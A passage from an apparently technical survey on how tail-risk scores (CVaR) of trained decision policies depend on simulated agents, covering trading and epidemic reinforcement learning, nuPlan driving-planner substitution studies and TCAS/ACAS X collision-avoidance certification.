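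The size of the difference is unclear because Zhang presents the tail results as plots and a table of arrows, without giving a CVaR or mean for any policy. Zhang also doesn't report the final number of episodes, but mentions runs of 400 and 200 episodes as examples of sample sizes that need trimming to a common number. The worst 1% would be four episodes out of 400 or two out of 200, although using several random seeds would add to these. The paper's definition of expected shortfall treats α as a confidence level, while its training procedure treats α as the tail fraction. Taken literally, the definition with α at 2.5% would average all but the best 2.5% of outcomes.

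The simulation includes an order book of the ABIDES type, but its price impact follows a formula. For a trade of u units at time t, positive for a purchase, the price is

$$p_t = m_t + \frac{s_t}{2}\,\text{sgn}(u_t) + \eta u_t + \sum_{j \ge 0} G(j)\,u_{t-j}$$

where m is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, s is the gap between them, η sets the immediate impact and G describes how the impact of a trade fades. Doubling a trade doubles the η term and therefore quadruples the cost it adds. That is a reasonable description of an ordinary day. It doesn't cover dealers who all withdraw at once. Zhang generates the index from a separate volatility model, so the hedger's trades change what the hedger pays but don't push the index into a fall.

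Zhang acknowledges most of these limits. All the tests use synthetic markets rather than recorded data, and the execution model leaves out order priority and better-informed traders. The price model also omits jumps and sudden changes of regime. This last omission is probably the most serious for a tail score, since Zhang's introduction names flash crashes, volatility spikes and liquidity droughts as the events that dominate the risk of such a book. Stress tests with stronger price impact and altered volatility partly address this gap.

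The paper also reports no violations of the hard limits whenever the safety layer could find a trade that met all of them. The layer's design almost guarantees this result, and a policy that stays within every limit can still lose a lot of money.

### A score that changes with the other trader

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (2021) describes an experiment with several learning traders in a simplified version of ABIDES. One agent replays recorded data for a single stock. Every second, each learner places an order, choosing whether to buy or sell and one of six price steps. The experiment compares an existing risk-averse method, RAQL, with two new ones, RA2-Q and RA2.1-Q, over 80 simulations. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation.

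| Pair of traders | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|
| RAQL and RAQL | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAQL and RA2-Q | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| RAQL and RA2.1-Q | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| RA2-Q and RA2-Q | 1.03 | 1.03 |

RAQL's ratio drops by a quarter when its opponent changes from a copy of itself to RA2.1-Q. This fits the earlier result that a return depends on both policies, but with only 80 simulations, chance alone could also explain the drop. If each ratio came from 80 independent, normally distributed returns, its standard error would be about 0.13.

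"Risk-sensitive" in the title refers to how the traders learn. The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is not a tail measure and counts unusually good episodes as risk. Policy A, the fast driver with rare crashes, has a Sharpe ratio of 8/14 = 0.57. A policy that returns 3 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1 has a ratio of 0.44, although it never returns less than 3. The paper's results therefore do not show whether RA2.1-Q also does better in the worst episodes.

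### Neetyabhas: an epidemic policy and its training

In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic in a community of 1,000 people over 100 days. Each person goes to work or school, goes home, and chooses whether to shop, wear a mask and accept a vaccine. They call these people rational agents because each one uses reinforcement learning to maximize their reward. The evaluated policy is the rule a simulated government uses each week to set the start and end of lockdowns and of vaccination for three age groups. The government's reward falls as more people are mildly ill or in hospital and as more households are short of supplies.

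The government has to rely on unreliable case counts, and people may disobey its orders, for example by breaking a lockdown. To prepare the policy for disobedience, Venugopalan and colleagues mixed each action during training with one chosen by an adversary. To handle errors in the case counts, they gave the network that predicts future rewards random weights and averaged over several draws. They added either, both or neither of these features to two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, making eight versions. They tested the versions with five levels of mask and vaccine supply, three initial infection rates and three noise levels, and ran each setting three times.

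The average reward in training was about the same for all eight versions, so Venugopalan and colleagues turned to other measures. Three of them use CVaR, following a set of reliability metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2020:

| What CVaR is applied to | Best version |
|---|---|
| Rewards at the beginning, middle and end of training | DDPG with both features, according to the text; TD3 with both, according to the figure caption |
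| Drops in reward from one point in training to the next | DDPG with both features |
| Drawdowns, the distance of the reward below its earlier peak | Plain TD3 |

The text is also inconsistent with a caption about whether TD3 or DDPG with both features performs best overall. Either way, comparing the tails ranks the versions here, which comparing the means did not.

However, the ranking is of learning processes, because the rewards come from successive stages of training and the policy changes from stage to stage. Suppose one algorithm produces policies with average returns of 4, 5, 6, 7 and finally 8, and another produces 5, 2, 7, 3 and finally 7.5. The first algorithm's returns never fall, while the second's have a drop and a drawdown of 4, so the first looks safer on both measures. But if the first ends with policy A and the second with policy B, the finished policies have 5% CVaRs of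 −30 and 3, so the algorithm with smoother training produced the more dangerous policy.

Training-time risk matters to developers, who want to know whether a second training run would work as well as the first. It would also matter to the public if a government let an algorithm experiment on a real population, but training in a simulator harms nobody. The people who live under the finished policy need to know how bad the worst epidemics would be under it. Measuring this requires freezing the policy and running it through many simulated epidemics.

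One measure in Venugopalan and colleagues' results comes closer to this. For infections, deaths, hospital cases and poverty, they add the peak of the average curve to the spread between repeated runs. By this measure, DDPG with both features was most often among the best two. But three runs of a setting have only a 14% chance of including one of the worst 5% of epidemics. Four different versions came first in the five supply scenarios, which may be partly chance. The government's reward also leaves out deaths, because the model produced very few, so a CVaR of this reward would not reflect them.

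Few studies seem to report the worst outcomes of a trained epidemic policy. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy for the British COVID-19 epidemic in Covasim, a detailed agent-based model of disease transmission. It reports that the policy is highly effective at containing the epidemic and protecting the economy. A tail result would add, for example, the average peak in hospital cases over the worst 5% of 10,000 simulated epidemics. For a health service with a fixed number of beds, that figure is probably more useful than the average peak over all 10,000.

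### How modellers check such simulations

Without a real trial, modellers usually rely on three checks. One is calibration, which means adjusting the model's parameters until its output matches data. Zhang, for instance, fits the volatility model to option prices or stylised templates. Venugopalan and colleagues instead take infection and hospitalisation rates by age from earlier models. Neither procedure tests how traders or citizens respond to a new policy.

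Another check is whether the model reproduces known regularities that the modeller didn't build in. Real share prices, for example, make extreme moves more often than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent days tend to follow one another. Karpe and colleagues compared their simulated market with a replay of real order-book data. Venugopalan and colleagues present the behaviour in their epidemic model as realistic because simulated people wore masks less as infections fell and sometimes rushed to the shops early on. Such a resemblance is some evidence for a model, but a modeller can usually find a few regularities that match and leave out those that don't.

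Two models can pass the same check and still assign different probabilities to extreme outcomes. Suppose a trading policy relies on twenty dealers, each absent on 5% of recorded days. In model 1, the dealers are absent independently. In model 2, all twenty are absent together on 1% of days, and on the other days each is independently absent with probability 4.04%. Both models match the recorded absence rate exactly, with an average of one dealer absent per day.

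A flexible policy returns 10 minus the number of absent dealers, while a prepaid policy arranges its trades in advance for a fee and always returns 4.

| Policy | Mean, both models | 1% CVaR, model 1 | 1% CVaR, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 9 | 5.7 | −10 |
| Prepaid | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The flexible policy has the better mean in both models. Its CVaR is better in model 1 but worse in model 2. Checking how often all the dealers withdraw on the same day would distinguish the models, but only with enough data. Even if model 2 is true, a 100-day record has a 37% chance of containing no such day.

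The third check is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes an assumption and reruns the simulation to see whether the conclusion still holds. In the dealer example, the modeller can keep each dealer's absence rate at 5% and raise the probability of a joint withdrawal from zero. The ranking reverses at about 0.11%, or one day in 900. At that rate, four years of trading would contain about one such day, so the data can hardly show whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. The evaluator can still report the threshold, which gives a risk manager a specific figure to debate. Sensitivity analysis is limited to the assumptions that someone thought to vary.

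### The Lucas critique

All three checks compare a model with the past. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such checks are not enough for judging a new policy, because people's habits are partly a response to the old one. If the policy changes, the habits may change too, and then a model fitted to the old habits will give wrong predictions even if it described the past perfectly.

As before, ρ is the rule that the other agents follow. A modeller who fits ρ to old records obtains ρ_old, the rule people followed under the old policy. The simulation then gives the score of a new policy π among people who follow ρ_old, but the evaluator wants its score among people who follow ρ_π, the rule they will adopt once π is in operation.

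Suppose dealers in the records renew their offers within a minute of a large sale, because large sales used to come one at a time. A policy trained among these dealers may learn to sell a large block every minute. Real dealers would soon notice the pattern and lower their offers before each sale, but the simulated ones keep buying at the old price. Training makes this worse because it rewards the policy for exploiting such habits. Tail scores may be especially vulnerable, because records contain few crises and a policy designed for crises changes people's incentives most when one occurs.

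The usual reply is to give the agents goals instead of habits and let them work out their behaviour again under each policy. In *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models*, Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) point out limitations in the two usual ways of modelling behaviour, hand-written rules and regressions on past data. They test reinforcement learners as a replacement in a simple game in which players in the minority win and in a simulation of influenza. One advantage, in their view, is that the modeller doesn't have to specify people's internal decision process, which often cannot be determined from data.

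But the modeller does have to specify what people want. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025), which introduces a platform for studying one person who learns in a population that doesn't, stresses that the choice of reward can strongly affect the learned behaviour. In the reward table of Venugopalan and colleagues, for example, a person loses 4 points for wearing the better mask. Someone who catches the disease loses ten times the percentage of people infected, with a minimum of 30 points. Ignoring other rewards, the mask is worth wearing at an infection rate of 5% if it lowers the chance of infection by at least 4/50, or 8 percentage points. At 3% or below, it has to lower that chance by about 13 percentage points. People therefore have less reason to wear masks as infections fall, the pattern that looked realistic. If the penalty for wearing the mask were 8 points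 instead of 4, both thresholds would double.

Two other results depend on similar choices. The simulated people shopped too much early in training because the penalties for it were small compared with those for infection. Vaccination also fell to as little as 40% of the population in some runs when the less effective vaccine was plentiful and the better one scarce. Venugopalan and colleagues explain that each person in the model receives either their preferred vaccine or none. Real people might well accept their second choice, so a government that relied on this simulation could badly misjudge the value of a cheaper, less effective vaccine.

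Besides assuming each agent's goals, the modeller must decide what the agent can observe, how long it learns and how close it comes to its best possible behaviour. A person given a day's notice of a lockdown will not respond as skilfully as a program trained on thousands of simulated lockdowns. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that agent-based models built on reinforcement learning can produce several optimal policies or trajectories, which makes algorithms harder to compare.

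An evaluator who accepts these drawbacks can hold the evaluated policy fixed and retrain the simulated agents until their behaviour settles. The evaluator then freezes the agents, so that the distribution of returns stays the same, and runs the episodes used to estimate CVaR. Repeating the procedure with other plausible goals for the agents and other random seeds gives a separate CVaR estimate each time, and these estimates can differ by far more than the sampling error of any one.

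## Substitution experiments: the same driving policies among different simulated drivers

Driving researchers can test how much a policy's score depends on the simulated drivers without retraining anything. They keep the policy fixed, replace the drivers around it, and run it again from the same starting situations. Most of these experiments report average scores, although changing the drivers affects the tail more than the average.

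### How far the tail can move

Suppose the same policy runs among two different sets of simulated drivers, which gives two distributions of returns. Their total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as "the return is below zero". If all returns lie in a range of width R, then

$$|\Delta \text{mean}| \le R\,d, \qquad |\Delta \text{CVaR}_\alpha| \le \frac{R\,d}{\alpha}$$

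The first inequality holds for the average of any quantity that stays within a range of width R. The second follows from writing CVaR as the maximum of q − E[max(q − G, 0)]/α over thresholds q. Only thresholds within the range of returns matter, and for those the shortfall max(q − G, 0) lies between 0 and R. Changing the drivers therefore shifts the average shortfall by at most Rd. This shifts the expression by at most Rd/α at each threshold, so its maximum, CVaR, also shifts by at most Rd/α.

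Policy A, the fast driver with rare crashes, reaches this limit. If the other drivers yield less often and A crashes in 4% of episodes instead of 2%, d is 0.02 and R is 100. The mean falls from 8 to 6, but the 5% CVaR falls 40 points, from −30 to −70, which equals the limit of 100 × 0.02/0.05.

The bound is much less useful for proving that a simulator is good enough. Two simulations that share their random numbers can give different returns only if some driver makes a different choice in one of them. Twenty drivers making thirty decisions each have 600 chances to do so. If returns range from 0 to 100, guaranteeing a 5% CVaR to within 10 points requires d to be at most 0.5%, which allows the simulated drivers to differ from real ones in only about one decision in 120,000. Most differences are harmless, but the bound doesn't separate them from the harmful ones, so swapping the drivers and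 measuring the effect is more informative.

### How simulated drivers choose their actions

Because replayed drivers do not react, they can hide a policy's faults as well as cause false collisions. *SimNet* (2021) describes a learned policy that would not start at an intersection until the car behind it moved slightly. Under log replay the policy drove off, because the car behind always moved as it had in the recording, but among reactive cars the policy stayed stopped.

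*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to control people and vehicles. But for collision-prone scenes, it records their movements once and replays them for every policy under test, so even these sophisticated agents cannot react to the policy.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

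$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v₀ is the desired speed, s₀ the minimum gap, T the time gap the driver wants to keep, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) sets these to 30 m/s, 2 m, 1.5 s, 2 m/s² and 3 m/s² respectively for a standard IDM car. At 15 m/s, with a leader 50 metres ahead at the same speed, such a car accelerates at 1.4 m/s². If another car is trying to merge from the next lane, a human would probably ease off, but the IDM car keeps the same acceleration because the formula contains no cars to the side. If the other car then enters the lane 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the IDM car brakes at 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

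Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that rule-based models such as IDM reproduce overall traffic patterns but reproduce the variation between individual drivers poorly. That variation includes the unusually aggressive and inattentive drivers who matter most for tail risk.

SMART is a learned model that predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text, with a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements instead of words. Given the map and the recent movements of all vehicles, it computes a probability for each possible next movement of each vehicle. A program picks one movement per vehicle, updates the scene and runs the model again. SMART agents can respond to cars in any lane, but in the version discussed below they select a movement only every half second and cannot alter it in between.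 They also learned only from recordings of human drivers, so their responses to a policy that drives unlike a human may be unrealistic.

Self-play agents learn by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained such agents on one graphics processor within about a day. In 10,000 new scenes, the agents reached 99.8% of their goals, and their combined rate of collisions and departures from the road was below 0.8%. Because these agents rarely fail, faults in an evaluated policy are easier to spot, but the simulation also lacks many of the human mistakes that the policy will meet on the road.

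Self-play rewards contain little information about driving customs, so the agents may behave in ways that no human would. Chang and colleagues therefore reward movements to which a token model like SMART assigns a high probability, and penalise the agents when their choices diverge from its predictions. Their agents observe only the current situation within 50 metres and have no memory, so they can't take into account that a car has been hesitating for the past five seconds.

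### The nuPlan substitution study

nuPlan is a simulator that takes its scenes from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each run lasts 15 seconds, and its users call the evaluated policy a planner. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced nuPlan's usual IDM traffic with SMART agents and tested the same planners in both. They used the planners' published versions without retraining them.

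A planner's score in a scene runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and safe distances. An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area reduces it to 0. The final score is the mean over all scenes. Hagedorn and colleagues used three sets of scenes:

- The standard set has 1,090 scenes of 14 types, such as turns and lane changes.
- The hard set has 280 scenes. For each type, its designers ran a strong rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, on 100 scenes and kept the 20 with the lowest scores.
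- The lane-change set has 30 scenes to which its designers added extra cars, with ten scenes each at low, medium and high density.

Their main table has 14 rows, but one is a replay of the human driver's recorded path, so it covers 13 planners. Imitation planners learn from recordings of human driving, hybrids combine learned parts with hand-written rules, and CaRL is the only one trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The table gives the average change in score when SMART replaced IDM:

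| Type of planner | Number | Standard scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners have more trouble with simple scenes and rule-based planners with hard ones. The evidence about rule-based planners is thin. One of the two tested, which drives by the IDM formula itself, lost nothing on the standard scenes and 7 points on the hard ones. The other, PDM-Closed, lost 4 points on the standard scenes and only 2 on the hard ones. Its loss on the hard scenes may be smaller partly because they were selected as scenes in which it had already done badly.

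The scores for individual planners show where the change of traffic matters most:

| Planner | Standard, IDM → SMART | Hard, IDM → SMART | Dense lane changes, IDM → SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 | 62 → 46 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 | 63 → 53 |
| DTPP (hybrid) | 64 → 62 | 47 → 47 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 | 74 → 42 |
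| GC-PGP (imitation) | 56 → 50 | 43 → 41 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 | 16 → 27 |

Nearly every score on the standard scenes fell with the new simulated drivers, but the ranking barely changed. Only one of the 78 pairs of planners switched order, and those two had been a point apart. Someone who only wanted to pick the best planner for ordinary traffic would have learned little from changing the simulated drivers.

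In dense lane changes, the simple IDM planner rose from fourth place to first, and DTPP fell from second to ninth. CaRL, the best planner on the other two sets with SMART traffic, came seventh. With SMART traffic, CaRL's score had risen from 63 to 69 at low density and from 38 to 49 at medium density. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that a safe lane change is often impossible in the densest scenes. Planners with hand-written rules tended to stay in their lane, while learned planners failed more abruptly.

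The replayed human path scored 94 among replayed cars, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars. The path was identical each time and lost points only because the other cars no longer did what the human had been reacting to. So a lower score in new traffic doesn't prove that the old score was too high.

### Another learned traffic model, another ranking

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned agents and got nearly the opposite result. They used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into plausible movements. Their IDM scores agree with those of Hagedorn and colleagues to within about a point, so the hard-scene results are easy to compare:

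| Driver of the tested car | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| Replayed human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |

PDM-Closed scores 16 points higher than PlanTF in SMART traffic but 6 points lower in diffusion traffic. Both groups cite realism scores on which their agents beat IDM, so using more realistic agents does not settle which planner is better.

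Peng and colleagues let the diffusion model drive only the cars most likely to interact with the planner and replayed the rest, so their traffic probably stays closer to the recording. The result for the replayed human path suggests this as an explanation for the gains, because such traffic would help both the replayed human and planners trained to imitate human driving. The similarity between Diffusion Planner and the diffusion agents cannot be the whole explanation, because PlanTF uses a different kind of model and gained more.

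*Driving is a Game* (2025) reuses the SMART agents and reports another reversal in rankings. Its planner, BIBeR, predicts how other drivers will respond to each possible manoeuvre, while a related planner, SPDM, assumes that they will keep their speed. On the 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM led by 84 to 81 among IDM cars, but BIBeR led by 70 to 63 among SMART cars. This makes sense, since predicting responses to a lane change is of little use if the other cars cannot anticipate it. The scores for older planners match averages from Hagedorn and colleagues' results, so they are not an independent replication.

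IDM and log replay are still common. Both *Mosaic* (2026) and *DriveAnchor* (2026) score planners on nuPlan with these two kinds of traffic.

### How passive drivers flatter a policy

Suppose a car can force its way into a gap or wait. Waiting always returns 8. Forcing returns 10 if the driver behind yields and −90 if not, so its mean return is 100y − 90, where y is the probability of yielding. Forcing has the higher mean return only if y is above 98%.

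If simulated drivers always yield, forcing returns 10 every time, and a reinforcement learner will soon choose it. If real drivers yield 96% of the time, forcing has a mean return of 6 and a 5% CVaR of −70. Training on CVaR instead of the mean would not have stopped the learner from choosing it, because a risk-averse learner can avoid only the risks that its simulator contains, and the CVaR of forcing was also 10 during training.

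*Waymax* (2023) tested this by changing the traffic in training as well as in evaluation. Its IDM cars follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed to avoid collisions. The learner received penalties only for collisions and for leaving the road. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision:

| Trained among | Tested among IDM cars | Tested among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 6.50% | 25.15% |
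| Replayed cars | 4.91% | 8.67% |

Replayed cars never brake for the learner, so some of these collisions would not happen on a real road. But both policies were tested among replayed cars, and the one trained among IDM cars collided almost three times as often. It also did slightly worse among the IDM cars it had trained with. *Waymax* attributes this to IDM cars stopping for the learner, which gives it little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself.

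The evidence about CaRL is weaker. It also trained among IDM cars, and Hagedorn and colleagues interpret its fall from 66 to 29 as sensitivity to that training. But rule-based planners, which are not trained, also lost 10 to 16 points in the same scenes, so training may not explain all of CaRL's fall. A better test would be to train a second CaRL among SMART agents and compare the two, which Hagedorn and colleagues suggest as a next step.

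CaRL's earlier results did not indicate a problem. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.87 among replayed cars and 93.12 among IDM cars. Neither kind of car deliberately closes a gap when another car tries to merge, so the similar scores don't show that the policy can cope with any traffic.

Passive traffic can also make a policy look worse than it is. Hagedorn and colleagues found that scores for lane changes and for starting a turn often fell less with SMART agents, or even rose. When the IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither side detects the other until they share a lane, which leads to collisions and emergency braking. With SMART agents, the same planner could score up to 12% higher. In ordinary driving, IDM cars inflated scores by leaving large gaps and yielding early, so replacing them mostly lowered scores for progress, comfort, safe distances and at-fault collisions.

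### What the scores leave out

All the nuPlan scores above are means, which give very little information about the tail. CaRL's mean of 90 on the standard scenes could come from scoring 90 in every scene, with a 5% CVaR of 90, or from scoring 100 in nine scenes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, with a CVaR of 0. The drop in its mean from 93 to 90 is compatible with almost any change in CVaR, including an improvement.

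Peng and colleagues also report success rates, the share of scenes with a score above 0. On the hard scenes in diffusion traffic, PDM-Closed succeeded in 80.9% and PlanTF in 79.4%. PlanTF's 6-point lead in the mean therefore comes from higher scores in the scenes where it succeeded. Even the best planner, Diffusion Planner, failed in 15.8% of the hard scenes. Every failure scores 0, so the worst 5% of scenes all score 0 for each of the eight planners tested, and the 5% CVaR cannot rank them.

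The SMART agents' lack of randomness is a more basic problem. Hagedorn and colleagues made every agent take its most probable movement, so each planner had exactly one result per scene. Results can still vary between scenes, but they exclude other drivers' rare choices. A simulated driver with a 96% probability of yielding and a 4% probability of pressing on will always yield. In the merging example, the forced merge then never fails, and its CVaR is 10 instead of −70, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

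Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForSim*, describe a similar effect in training traffic agents, where simulated futures that always follow the most likely option converge on the same behaviour even if they begin with different manoeuvres. Chang and colleagues found that choosing at random among the five most probable movements generally made traffic more realistic than always taking the most probable one. This is still a compromise for tail estimates, because movements ranked below fifth are never chosen.

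The dense lane-change results also rest on only ten scenes. Each scene can change the average by at most 10 points, so CaRL's 37-point fall means that it did worse in at least four of them. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In IDM traffic, CaRL scored 38 at medium density and 66 at high density, even though extra traffic is unlikely to make changing lanes easier. The worst 5% of ten scenes is half a scene, so there are too few scenes for a useful tail estimate.

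### Random and self-play traffic

Later work has restored some of the missing variation. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) draw each vehicle's next movement at random from a learned distribution. They also give extra weight to the tail when training their planner, but that tail comes from a distribution of deliberate attacks by other vehicles, so it does not represent the worst 5% of ordinary trips.

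Chang and colleagues used their self-play agents to score 38 planners, including ten variants of IDM that ranged from cautious to aggressive. They compared these scores with those from log replay and from CAT-K, a fine-tuned version of SMART. The self-play scores correlated less strongly with the replay scores than the CAT-K scores did, especially for collisions. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their agents react more and produce fewer false collisions.

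*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) scores 64 planners under log replay, treats those scores as correct, and gives simulated agents credit for reproducing them. It therefore counts agreement with replay as a merit, while the other study counts it as a weakness. A low correlation with the replay scores could mean that simulated agents react sensibly, but erratic agents would also lower it. Neither comparison establishes which planners are safer.

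None of these experiments measures how the CVaR of a fixed driving policy changes with the simulated drivers, although computing time is not the main obstacle. An evaluator could run each of the 280 hard scenes 100 times, choosing the simulated drivers' movements at random, for a total of 28,000 episodes per planner. On one graphics processor, Chang and colleagues simulated 22.5 eight-second scenes per second with SMART and 212 with their self-play agents. nuPlan's runs last 15 seconds, so at those speeds simulating the traffic would take about 39 minutes with SMART or 4 minutes with the self-play agents, plus the planner's own computing time. From the repeats, the evaluator could estimate how much each scene's outcome depends on the other drivers' choices, but they would add no new starting situations. To compare planners by CVaR at the 5% level, the evaluator would also have to score failures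 by severity, such as the speed of impact, instead of giving them all a 0.

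## Certification studies: aircraft collision avoidance with modelled pilots

Aviation authorities have used simulated encounters since the early 1980s to help decide whether to approve collision avoidance systems. This is probably the longest-established use of simulation to judge a decision policy before approval. As in the driving experiments, the score depends on the simulated agents. These include the system's user, a simulated pilot, because the system only gives advice and the pilot has to carry it out. The studies count dangerous approaches instead of computing CVaR, so they measure how often very bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are.

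### Written rules and a computed table

International rules require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or level off, for example. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, outline how the hand-written rules of TCAS lead to an advisory:

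1. Extend both aircraft's current paths in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close to each other, an advisory is due.
2. Project a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and choose the direction that gives more vertical separation.
3. Among the advisories in that direction, issue the mildest one that achieves the required separation.

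In their example, the required separation is 400 feet. Telling the pilot not to climb would not achieve this, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS does not command a descent at 2,500. Many other rules deal with exceptions. The logic's specification runs to 744 pages, as Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, and the effects of changing any one rule are hard to predict.

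ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, looks up its advice in a numeric table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the current advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories. Under the transition rule, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalty is large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

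Dynamic programming then fills in the table, starting at the moment when the aircraft meet and working backwards:

$$Q_\tau(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(s',a')$$

Here Q is the expected total reward of giving advisory a in state s with τ time steps left, R is the immediate reward and T is the transition rule. In flight, ACAS X does not know the exact state, so it averages the table's values over the likely states and gives the advisory with the highest average.

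This is planning with a known model. The designers supply all the probabilities in T, so the algorithm calculates the consequences instead of learning them by trial and error. The table also maximises an expected value, so how cautious its advisories are depends entirely on the size of the penalties. If the penalty were 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an advisory, ACAS X would give an advisory whenever doing so lowered the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

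The designers of ACAS X chose the penalties partly by trial and error. Katz and colleagues report that the designers spent 15 months simulating the system, adjusting it and simulating it again. The simulations were therefore used to design the system as well as to test it.

### From radar recordings to a risk ratio

Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, far too few to compare two systems. Safety studies therefore count near mid-air collisions, or near collisions for short, using the same limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as the stress tests of ACAS X. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. A typical study has five steps:

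1. Find close encounters in radar recordings and fit an encounter model, which gives the probabilities of different starting positions, speeds, turns and climbs.
2. Sample a large number of encounters from the model.
3. Simulate each one without the collision avoidance system.
4. Simulate it again with the system, letting the simulated pilots respond to its advice.
5. Count the near collisions in both cases and calculate the risk ratio.

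$$\text{Risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}$$

A ratio of 0 means that no near collisions remain, and a ratio above 1 means that the system does more harm than good.

The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. TCAS uses the same assumptions to select its advisories. A test with this pilot therefore measures how well TCAS works when pilots respond as assumed.

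*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared TCAS 7.1 with version 7.0. The upgrade addressed two problems. First, version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory that was no longer working, which probably contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Second, some pilots responded to the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction, so version 7.1 announces "Level off, level off" instead.

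The encounter model came from nine months of American radar data, with 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Espindle and colleagues drew 500,000 encounters by importance sampling. They also quote results from an earlier study with a European encounter model, which tested only the change to reversals:

| Other aircraft | US model, 7.0 → 7.1 | European model, before → after change |
|---|---|---|
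| Follows its advisories | 1.61% → 1.59% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Ignores its advisories | 9.85% → 9.61% | 23.1% → 20.2% |
| Has no TCAS | 12.46% → 12.29% | 23.1% → 22.1% |

The improvement from 1.61% to 1.59% is tiny, but both versions faced the same encounters, so Espindle and colleagues could count the cases in which only one of them failed. Per billion flight hours, version 7.1 prevented 11.8 near collisions that version 7.0 did not, and version 7.0 prevented 0.67 that version 7.1 did not. The upgrade was therefore better in the simulated airspace, though only slightly when both pilots followed their advisories.

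Changing the encounter model made far more difference than changing the version of TCAS. In the American model, 60% to 75% of the aircraft fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. The European encounters are harder because TCAS predicts paths less reliably when aircraft start or stop climbing.

### The European study of ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, or about 400 years of jet traffic at today's worldwide level. The simulation covers only the minute or so around each encounter. The encounter model is based on over 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Some of the recorded aircraft had been following TCAS advice, so the modellers removed the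 effect of each advisory they could identify. Otherwise, the simulated flights without a collision avoidance system would have included some of the benefit of TCAS.

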